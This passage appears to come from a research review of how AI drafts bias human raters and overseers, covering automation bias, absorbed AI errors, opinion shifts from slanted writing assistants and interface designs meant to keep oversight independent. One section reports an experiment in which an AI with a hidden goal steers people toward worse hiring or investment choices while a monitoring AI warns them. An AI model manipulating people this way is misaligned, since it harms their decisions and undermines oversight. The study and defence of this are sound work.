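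Carelessness doesn't explain Vicente and Matute's results well, though. The AI had mislabeled images with 40 percent dark cells. Images with 60 percent dark cells are about equally hard, so a careless person should misjudge those too. In the second stage of the 2023 experiment, people who had used the AI got only 2 percent of the 60 percent images wrong, compared with 18 percent of the type the AI had mislabeled. They also saw five new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule didn't cover. They classified 58 percent of these in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 43 percent for people who had never used it. They seem to have learned the AI's cutoff between healthy and diseased tissue.

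In another 2023 experiment, errors on the mislabeled type fell only from 37 to 33 percent when the AI's labels disappeared. A second group practiced the task alone first, but this did not protect them, and their error rate rose from 7 percent to 37 percent once the labels appeared.

In the first of these 2023 experiments, 58 percent of participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes, and in the other, 81 percent had. In the 2026 experiment in the table, those who noticed errors estimated that about 20 percent of the AI's labels were wrong, close to the true 17 percent. People can evidently know roughly how often an AI is wrong without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

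Vicente and Matute write that the influence lasts "in the long term", but they ran the second stage in the same session. Their experiments show that people can keep making the AI's errors minutes after its labels stop, and can make them on images it never labeled.

### Drift in answers that people give first

A judge-first display, in which people record an answer before they see the AI's, would seem to protect at least that first answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether those first answers stay independent. Participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the AI gave that answer about 65 percent of the time. The researchers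 had trained it on people who answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time, and it had exaggerated their slight bias.

Before working with the AI, participants answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. During 300 trials with it, the rate among their first answers rose from 50.7 percent in the first block to 61.4 percent in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer to the same set, so they can't have been copying it. By the end, they had moved about three quarters of the way from their original rate to the AI's.

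Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift, partly because those answers were less biased. Believing that the answers came from an AI also contributed. When the researchers presented the same AI's answers as another person's, the rate reached only 55.3 percent.

In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One algorithm overestimated this by 25 points on average. After 30 trials with it, participants' average overestimate had risen from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with this algorithm for five blocks. Their bias averaged about 5 points and grew over time. Participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

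The AI stayed in use throughout both tasks, so the results show that its influence spread to new items but not that it lasted. A third experiment removed it. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, then looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed white men. They chose the white man 32 percent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 percent afterwards. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28 to 27 percent. Glickman and Sharot note that nobody yet knows how long such effects last.

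### Opinions after writing with an AI

Judging faces and dots leaves little room for reasoning, but some overseers must form opinions on contested questions, such as whether a chatbot's answer about social policy is fair. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had a GPT-3-based writing assistant that suggested ways to continue their text. The researchers had secretly set it to argue for one side. Participants then gave their own opinion in a survey.

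In the survey, 45 percent of those with the favorable assistant agreed that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The favorable assistant shifted survey opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Each shifted the opinions in the posts by about 0.5, so participants' survey answers moved roughly 40 percent as far as their writing did. The two scales differ, but the gap suggests participants wrote some things they did not come to believe.

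Few people noticed the slant. Among those who already agreed with the assistant, 10 percent found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed. Only about 14 percent of people guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, so a wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain much of the result.

A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Mor Naaman of the earlier team, extended this to standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. It included two experiments with more than 2,500 participants in total, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American reported that people who saw the slanted suggestions shifted their positions toward the AI's. Three quarters of participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced",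 according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*.

Jakesch and colleagues mention self-perception theory as a possible explanation for these shifts. It holds that people without firm attitudes infer their opinions from their own behavior, so a rater who copies a label and then has to justify it in writing might come to believe the justification. But in the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, attitudes also shifted among people who saw the suggestions and used none of them, so self-perception can't fully explain the shifts. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another explanation. People who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and start evaluating and developing the AI's. Even someone who rejects a suggestion has then spent time thinking about the AI's side of the question instead of their own. Overseers who read a critique before the response may be in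 a similar position.

### Whether warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants, before or after writing, that the AI was biased. "Nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American.

The evidence from the tissue task is more favorable but mixed. In the experiment in the table, warned people made nearly as many errors as unwarned people while the AI's labels were on the screen (32 percent versus 35 percent). Afterwards, the warned group did not differ significantly from either the unwarned group or people who had never used the AI, so this is weak evidence that the warning prevented absorption. An earlier experiment with the same warning gave a clearer result. Warned people had an error rate of 17 percent with the AI and about 14 percent afterwards, compared with 30 percent and about 28 percent for unwarned people. The warning did not clearly change how people classified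 the ambiguous images in either experiment.

The way the AI's accuracy is described may matter too. Students who read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong made fewer errors with the AI than students who read nothing about its accuracy. The improvement was not statistically significant for students who read that 80 percent were correct. After the AI was removed, the three groups did not differ significantly.

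Warnings may work better in the tissue task because a suspicious participant can check the AI's label against a simple rule. Someone writing about the death penalty has no such rule and may not know which of their thoughts came from the AI.

A warning can also make people too resistant to an AI's arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, some after reading that its training data favored the political party they opposed. ChatGPT persuaded the warned participants less. But the researchers had told it to stay truthful and to argue for the consensus view among economists, on topics where the participants held a different view, so the warning may have kept some people from learning something true.

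### Haste, weak opinions and repetition

The persuasion models imply that opinions formed from quick cues are weak and short-lived. If so, haste could lead raters to adopt more of the AI's judgments while coming to believe fewer of them. Suppose unhurried raters adopt 30 percent of wrong drafts and come to believe half of those, while hurried raters adopt 60 percent and come to believe a fifth. Haste then doubles the number of wrong labels, but the share of wrong drafts that raters go on believing falls from 15 to 12 percent. A developer could correct most of the wrong labels by removing the drafts and having people label the items again.

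None of the experiments above tests this, because none varied the time limit and then measured what people believed without the AI. In the closest one, by Jakesch and colleagues, the assistant shifted people's posts by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1 if they finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 if they took four to six minutes. This fits the first half of the prediction, but people chose their own pace, so those who hurried may have differed in other ways. The researchers did not report whether the quick writers' survey answers shifted more or less than other people's.

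The tissue experiments count somewhat against the second half. The AI gave participants only a cue, a colored label without reasons, yet its influence persisted after the labels were removed. But dual-process theory concerns how well attitudes last over days or weeks and withstand counterargument, which a retest within the same session can't show.

Even if each draft leaves only a weak trace, a rater may see thousands of them. Suppose each draft moves a rater's standard a fraction α of the remaining distance toward the AI's, and the rater loses a fraction δ of the accumulated shift before the next item. The shift eventually settles at

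α / (α + δ)

of the full distance. If α is 0.002 and δ is 0.001, a single draft has an effect too small to detect, but the rater ends up two thirds of the way to the AI's standard. They get 95 percent of the way to that point within 1,000 items, or about five working days at the pace of the unaided raters in the DeepMind experiment. If raters forget faster, with δ at 0.02, the shift never exceeds 9 percent. Repetition therefore matters only if forgetting between items is slow compared with learning. The steady drift in Glickman and Sharot's experiments suggests that it can be, at least within a session, but nights and weekends away from the task might undo much of the effect.

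Vicente and Matute cite a report by Kwong and colleagues on a group of clinicians whose decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the model used. A case study can't rule out other causes, but this one suggests that experts too may adopt an AI's standard without meaning to.

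To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could give raters AI drafts for several weeks, set a tight deadline for half of the raters, and then test everyone without drafts after a day and again after a month. If the persuasion models are right, the hurried raters should follow more wrong drafts than the others during those weeks, but the AI's influence on them should fade more by the end of the month.

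### Telling learning from bias

A lasting change in a rater's judgment can be an improvement. Suppose the guidelines say that a sentence is inaccurate if any date in it is wrong, and a new rater tends to overlook dates. After a month of working with good AI drafts, the rater checks every date without prompting. This change is as lasting as absorbing an error would be, but it improves the rater's work. Glickman and Sharot found such an improvement in the dots task, where the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 after they worked with an accurate algorithm.

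To tell whether overseers' opinions have changed or only their answers, a developer needs items on which the AI repeatedly makes the same mistake, because raters can't pick up a pattern from scattered errors. Glickman and Sharot also tested an algorithm whose errors were as large as the biased one's but went in both directions, and it produced no detectable bias in people.

The developer would then give raters new items without drafts. Some should be of a kind that the AI gets right but people often get wrong, and others of a kind that the AI gets wrong but people usually get right. The table shows invented results for four groups.

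| Accuracy without drafts | AI right, people often wrong | AI wrong, people usually right |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw drafts | 60% | 80% |
| Only copied the drafts | 60% | 80% |
| Learned the correct standard | 75% | 80% |
| Absorbed the AI's standard, errors included | 75% | 60% |

If the AI is right on 85 percent of items, raters who absorbed its standard would be right on about 73 percent, compared with 63 percent for those who never saw a draft. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the drafts had trained the raters well. Only the last column shows that these raters have become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

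Many questions of tone or fairness have no correct answer. For these, the developer can instead give two groups drafts with opposite slants, as Jakesch and colleagues did. If the groups still disagree when they later answer without the drafts, the drafts have changed people's opinions.

Absorption also makes adoption harder to measure. In Vicente and Matute's 2023 study, the error rate was 35% with the AI, 18% when the same people later worked unaided, and 6% in the comparison group. Measured against the comparison group, the AI added 29 percentage points of error. Measured against the same people's later answers, it would have appeared to add only 17. A developer who takes unaided labels from raters who normally work with drafts would likewise underestimate the drafts' effect, and any correction based on those labels would leave part of the AI's bias in place. Those labels should come from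 people who have not worked with that AI.

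## Interface designs that keep the overseer's judgment independent

Keeping a permanent staff of raters who never see AI drafts would be expensive, so most developers who use drafts need other ways to keep raters' judgments independent. They can change what a draft contains, when raters see it, and how much work it takes to reject.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant with no assistance. Each condition had its own group of about 72 raters. The table shows how each version changed accuracy on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident in its verdict. Its verdicts on those sentences were right 60.5 percent of the time.

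| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
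| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

An evidence-only display, which shows the sources and quotations the AI found but not its reasoning or verdict, produced the best result. Overall accuracy was 73.3 percent with this display, compared with 67.3 percent for unaided raters, and no other display produced a statistically significant overall gain. Accuracy was 79.3 percent when the AI was right, compared with 71.3 percent unaided, and 64.0 percent when the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5 percent unaided.

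Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86 percent. But their overall accuracy was only 69.8 percent, which implies about 45 percent accuracy when the AI was wrong. Under the copying model, they copied about 27 percent of wrong drafts and about half of correct ones. They were therefore fairly selective, but they still lost 16 points of accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, where the developer most needed their judgment.

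Some entries marked "no clear change" may reflect real harm. Among the displays that showed a verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict, the worst result on cases where the AI was wrong was equivalent to a fall from 61.5 to about 53 percent, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

An evidence-only display probably works because it saves raters much of the searching but gives them no answer to copy. The AI's selection seems to matter, since unsorted search results took raters the longest to get through and didn't help. But selecting evidence is also a kind of judgment, and an assistant that quoted only one side's sources could mislead raters without stating a verdict. This experiment did not test such an assistant.

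*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment. Eighty people judged claims that others had written to be hard to check. One group saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, another saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one of why the claim was true and one of why it was false.

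| | Accuracy, ChatGPT right | Accuracy, ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |

When ChatGPT was wrong, the passages appear to have helped people much less if the explanation was shown too, although each group had only 16 people. Neither the passages nor the explanation made people more accurate than ChatGPT, which was right on 78 percent of the claims.

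The main drawback of showing evidence is that it slows people down. In an hour, people could judge about 59 claims with explanations or 24 with passages, at nearly the same overall accuracy (74 and 73 percent). An employer who paid for volume would choose the explanations. At that pace, the people with passages can't have read them in full, because ten paragraphs came to almost 1,900 words. They probably looked for the keywords the interface highlighted. Jain's raters also took longer per sentence with any form of assistance than with none, and those with the evidence-only display averaged about four minutes per sentence.

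Neither experiment imposed a strict time limit on each item. A rater with one minute might not finish reading the evidence, and would then be judging more or less unaided. That would prevent the rater from copying the assistant's judgment, but the developer would gain nothing from the assistant.

An AI's reasoning can help overseers when it is quick to check. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts, with suggestions from an AI. Full explanations reduced over-reliance more than partial ones, and both worked better than no explanation. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) reports that showing an AI's intermediate steps helped on difficult tasks where its advice was misleading, if people explicitly considered the steps. An explanation of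 a factual claim is harder to check because a reader has to open the sources to see whether it summarizes them fairly.

### Two opposed drafts

Showing a rater two drafts with opposite verdicts leaves the rater no obvious verdict to copy, but it also doubles the reading. In Jain's experiment, raters shown opposing drafts judged 64.9 percent of the sentences correctly, slightly below the rate for unaided raters, and may have ignored the drafts. This display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and the developers had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

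In Si's experiment, arguments for both sides raised accuracy from 35 to 56 percent on claims ChatGPT got wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent on claims it got right. ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a false claim by inventing a detail, such as moving a baseball manager from fifth to third in the all-time rankings. Recchia's participants also became less willing to follow the AI after reading both sides, without a clear gain in accuracy.

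These results are less favorable than those of the debate experiments by Rahman and Carro. Their participants spent several minutes on the subject and followed an exchange in which each side could answer the other. Jain's and Si's participants saw two separate texts. That format is more realistic for a hurried rater, but it probably doesn't help much.

### Sending people only the uncertain items

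A developer can also use the AI's confidence to decide which items people see. In Jain's study, using majority votes of unaided raters for the 280 sentences the AI was uncertain about raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7 to 89.3 percent. When the raters had the evidence-only display, accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

Routing also saves labor. Five ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take about 95 hours at the pace of the evidence-assisted raters. Five unaided ratings for each of the 1,918 sentences would take about 380 hours at the pace of the first wave, and the result would be less accurate.

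Practice may explain part of the two-point gain from the evidence. The unaided ratings came from the study's first wave, while the evidence-assisted ratings came from a later wave open to everyone who had already taken part. When the researchers ran both conditions together in the final wave, accuracy was 90.3 percent with unaided raters and 90.5 percent with evidence-assisted ones. They also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to make the results look slightly better than they would on new sentences.

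By the final wave, raters' unaided accuracy on the uncertain sentences had risen from 67.3 to 74.1 percent. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent. The assistant had not changed, so a display that helps new raters may need replacing once they gain experience.

Under routing, nobody checks the AI's confident answers. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and about 125 of those errors were in confident answers, so a developer who relied on routing would miss more than half of the errors, however good the raters were. To estimate how many errors routing misses, the developer would also have to send people a random sample of the confident answers.

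### Answering before the draft appears

Researchers classify judge-first displays as a form of cognitive forcing. The term comes from medicine, where it means anything that interrupts a quick decision and makes people think, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of cognitive forcing with AI advice to an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021).

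Participants in that experiment looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in 75 percent of meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64 percent of the time and the right one 8 percent of the time. With cognitive forcing, these figures were 48 and 27 percent. People without AI help chose the right ingredient in 49 percent of the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 56 percent without forcing to 57 percent with it, which implies that forcing made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right.

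The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no strong reason to prefer judge-first displays over a delay. Participants found all three more complex than the ordinary display, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A developer who let raters choose their display might therefore end up with the least effective one. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from forcing than others did.

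Later researchers have mostly also found that it matters whether people see the AI's judgment before or after making their own. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI. Incorrect support harmed people's judgments more when they saw it before making their own.

However, people can also stick to their first answer when the AI is right. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Those who gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI disagreed, they rarely revised their diagnosis and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so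 ignoring it was not a safe default.

Confidence seems to explain some of this reluctance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58. If people at confidence level 2 switched half the time, those at level 4 would switch about a quarter of the time. The analysis adjusted for whether the first answer and the AI's answer were right, so the pattern isn't just a result of confident people keeping correct answers.

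If the AI is accurate, showing its opinion first may lead to better judgments than showing it second. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 82 percent when they used an AI as a second opinion, and 85 percent when they used it as a first opinion. The AI alone scored 87 percent. The three-point gap could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher on final diagnoses and next steps. Under the copying model, showing the AI's opinion first is also better whenever the AI is more accurate than the person.

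It is unclear whether answering first takes longer. Fogliato's radiologists took no longer when they did so, but Swaroop's hurried puzzle solvers needed 55 seconds instead of 41. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, found that time pressure can reverse the benefit of working alone first. Their 393 participants read seven documents about a polluted town and wrote an essay on whether its council should accept a company's settlement offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot at the start, throughout, near the end, or never.

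With 30 minutes, participants who started alone tended to write better essays. With 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start did better, averaging 3.80 points if they had it only at the start and 3.49 if they kept it throughout, compared with 2.75 for those who never had it. But essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents, which a chatbot can supply quickly, and the researchers had found no case of this one misrepresenting a document. The experiment therefore shows that withholding a good assistant makes hurried people's essays worse, but not how well hurried people catch a bad assistant's errors. In Swaroop's experiment, hurried people repeated fewer of the assistant's errors when they had answered first.

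Developers can also ask raters for less than a full answer. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes an interface in which experts highlight relevant passages or write notes before the AI does anything. The AI can then put their points into a standard form but can't add its own criteria. This may suit hurried raters better, since highlighting a sentence takes a few seconds.

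Asking reviewers questions about the draft is another form of forcing, but the evidence for it is weaker. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the text it produced. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and others had to say what would happen if one step changed. The assumptions group accepted fewer faulty outputs than the "what if" group, but neither group clearly differed from people who had no questions. After adjustment for personal traits and task, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the output correctly than people without questions, the reverse of the unadjusted ranking. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful. *Who Does What?* (2026) also cites evidence that forcing can make automation bias worse, and that physicians get tired of frequent alerts.

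### Warnings and "I don't know" buttons

A warning is easy to add to an interface, which may explain its popularity. *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested one with six analysts who marked which of 13 topics appeared in school improvement plans. Without seeing the AI's labels, the analysts agreed with them 54.6 percent of the time. Seeing the labels raised agreement to 73.4 percent, and adding an explicit warning about anchoring lowered it only to 71.4 percent, which removed about a tenth of the increase.

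The analysts also worked faster with the warning, at 90 words per minute compared with 71 with the suggestions alone. Akter and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have relied on the AI despite the warning. But everyone worked unaided first, then with suggestions, and then with suggestions and the warning, so they may have been faster because they had more practice.

In Jain's experiment, every display carried a warning that the assistant could be misleading, but raters still over-relied on three of the displays. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, telling annotators that suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Vicente and Matute's warning did reduce errors in one tissue experiment, where people could check each label against a simple rule.

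Letting raters answer "I don't know" seemed promising in Street and Kingstone's experiment because it kept distracted people from guessing. However, people may stop using that option once they have a draft from an AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that participants declined to answer 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. Paying participants for accuracy raised the second figure only to 7 percent. A developer who wants to know when raters are unsure should probably ask them before showing the draft.

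### The effort of disagreeing

Many interfaces let raters accept a draft with one click but require a correction or a written reason if they reject it. In Beck's emissions experiment, annotators who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures. A simple calculation shows how extra work could have this effect even on a careful rater. Suppose a wrong label costs the rater L, through lost bonuses or a lower quality score, and rejecting the draft takes extra work worth c. If p is the probability that the draft is wrong, rejecting it pays only if

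p > 1/2 + c/(2L).

At $15 an hour, a 40-second explanation for rejecting a draft costs the rater about 17 cents. If a wrong label costs them 50 cents, they should reject a draft only when they think it has at least a 67 percent chance of being wrong, so they would knowingly accept some drafts they think are probably wrong.

Making accepting and rejecting take equal effort removes this bias. The developer could require a short reason for either choice, or let raters reject with one click and send the item to someone else for correction. Requiring a reason for every item takes more time, and hurried raters may start pasting the same sentence. None of the experiments here directly compared equal with unequal effort.

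Pay can also make up for the extra effort of disagreeing, but its effect may depend on what the developer rewards. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they were right at least 80 percent of the time. The bonus slowed raters down without raising overall accuracy or reducing over-reliance on the AI's verdicts. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that rewarding independent decisions reduced over-reliance and improved joint performance. The two studies used different tasks, so the form of the reward may not explain the different results. Paying for independence might also lead raters to disagree with correct drafts.

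A minimum viewing time is a cruder way to equalize effort, since accepting a draft immediately no longer saves time. But the 30-second wait in the meal experiment delayed the suggestion, so people could think before they had an answer to copy. If the draft is already on the screen, a timer may just give them longer to look at it. Extra time alone barely helped participants in Rastogi's larger experiment, and in Si's experiment time spent hardly correlated with accuracy (r = 0.10).

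### Planted errors with feedback

Developers can test whether raters check drafts by planting known errors in them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Wrong suggestions are presumably much rarer in an ordinary clinic, so average accuracy there would show little of this difference.

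*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites a paper with "reliance drills" in its title, about monitoring people's dependence on AI. Like a fire drill, a reliance drill is meant to test people's response before a real emergency. It could also train raters if they learn the correct answer afterwards, and Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more faulty answers when they received both feedback and money. Without feedback, planted errors made Zouhar's translators more careful but not Beck's annotators.

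Planted errors also give raters a financial reason to check, but only if checking is quick. If one draft in 20 contains a planted error and a check takes two minutes, the developer would have to deduct more than $10 for each missed error to make checking worthwhile for a rater whose time is worth $15 an hour. With a 12-second check, just over $1 would be enough, so it makes more sense to speed up the check first.

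Assessing one person takes many planted errors. A rater who catches 10 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. The errors must also resemble the AI's real ones, since raters who catch every wrong digit may still miss a misapplied rule. The developer has to remove the planted items from the final data. Raters who know about the planted errors may also spend their time looking for them.

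### A second AI that flags persuasion

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", an AI that read a person's conversation with another AI and privately warned the person if it detected manipulation. The warden couldn't block messages or see the other AI's private reasoning. The 120 participants, some of whom had a warden, talked to an AI before making decisions such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. In half of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate.

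The manipulative AI achieved its goal 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one, even though the warden was the weaker model. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant in the hiring task. When the AI was honest, the warden lowered the rate of appropriate decisions by 8.6 percentage points, partly because it mistook ordinary discussion of trade-offs for steering.

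If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warden helps on balance only when more than about 20 percent of conversations are manipulative (8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6)). Most AI drafts are probably honest but sometimes wrong, and a warden that looks for manipulation might not flag a wrong date. The warden's warnings are also written by an AI. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, and a hurried rater could adopt its judgment as readily as the first AI's.

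### How to divide 100 rater hours

Suppose a developer has 100 rater hours, costing $1,500 at $15 an hour, and an AI draft for every item. Raters can see the draft with the item (aided), answer before seeing it (judge-first), or never see it (unaided). As in the measurement section's main example, the draft is right 85 percent of the time, unaided raters are right 75 percent of the time, and aided raters copy 60 percent of drafts. Assume that judge-first raters copy half that share. If aided raters finish 30 items an hour, judge-first raters would finish about 22 and unaided raters about 28, based on the timings of Swaroop's hurried participants.

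Each item gets one rating, and the developer assigns items at random. The margins of error below are for 95 percent confidence.

| Hours aided / judge-first / unaided | 100 / 0 / 0 | 80 / 10 / 10 | 50 / 25 / 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items labeled | 3,000 | 2,900 | 2,750 |
| Labels that are correct | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Wrong drafts that raters catch | 30% | 36% | 46% |
| Estimate of aided copying | None | 60% ± 8 | 60% ± 7 |
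| Estimate of judge-first switching | None | 30% ± 11 | 30% ± 7 |

If the developer spends all 100 hours on aided rating, it gets the most labels and the highest average accuracy, but it can't tell that raters are missing 70 percent of the wrong drafts. The labels would match the drafts 87 percent of the time, which could just as well mean that the drafts are excellent.

Moving 20 hours to the other conditions yields 100 fewer labels and lowers accuracy by about one point, but it lets the developer compare aided labels with unaided ones. Unaided raters disagree with the hidden draft on 32.5 percent of items, while aided raters disagree with the visible draft on 13 percent. Aided raters evidently keep only 40 percent (13 / 32.5) of the disagreements they would otherwise have had, and copy the draft in the other 60 percent. This calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The 50/25/25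 split barely improves the estimate, so it makes sense mainly for a developer who cares more about catching the AI's errors than about the number of labels.

The judge-first items show which answers people changed as well as how often. In the 80/10/10 split, raters would initially disagree with the draft on about 72 of the 220 judge-first items. That is enough for a rough average but not for judging individual raters, because each of the 20 would have only three or four disagreements. The developer needs experts to label these items to find out whether the changes were mistakes. The rater would have been right and the AI wrong in only about 25 of the 72.

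Under any of these splits, comparing labels won't reveal a mistake that raters and the AI both make, so the developer also needs expert labels for a random sample. The estimate of copying will also be too low if the unaided raters have adopted the AI's standard, so the unaided hours should go to people who have never seen the AI's drafts.

The budget is also too small to measure the effect of haste with any precision. Suppose the developer uses the 80/10/10 split and sets a deadline for half the hours in each condition. If the deadline raised copying from 40 to 60 percent, the estimated increase would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so a 10-point effect would probably go unnoticed. Halving the margin would take about 400 hours.
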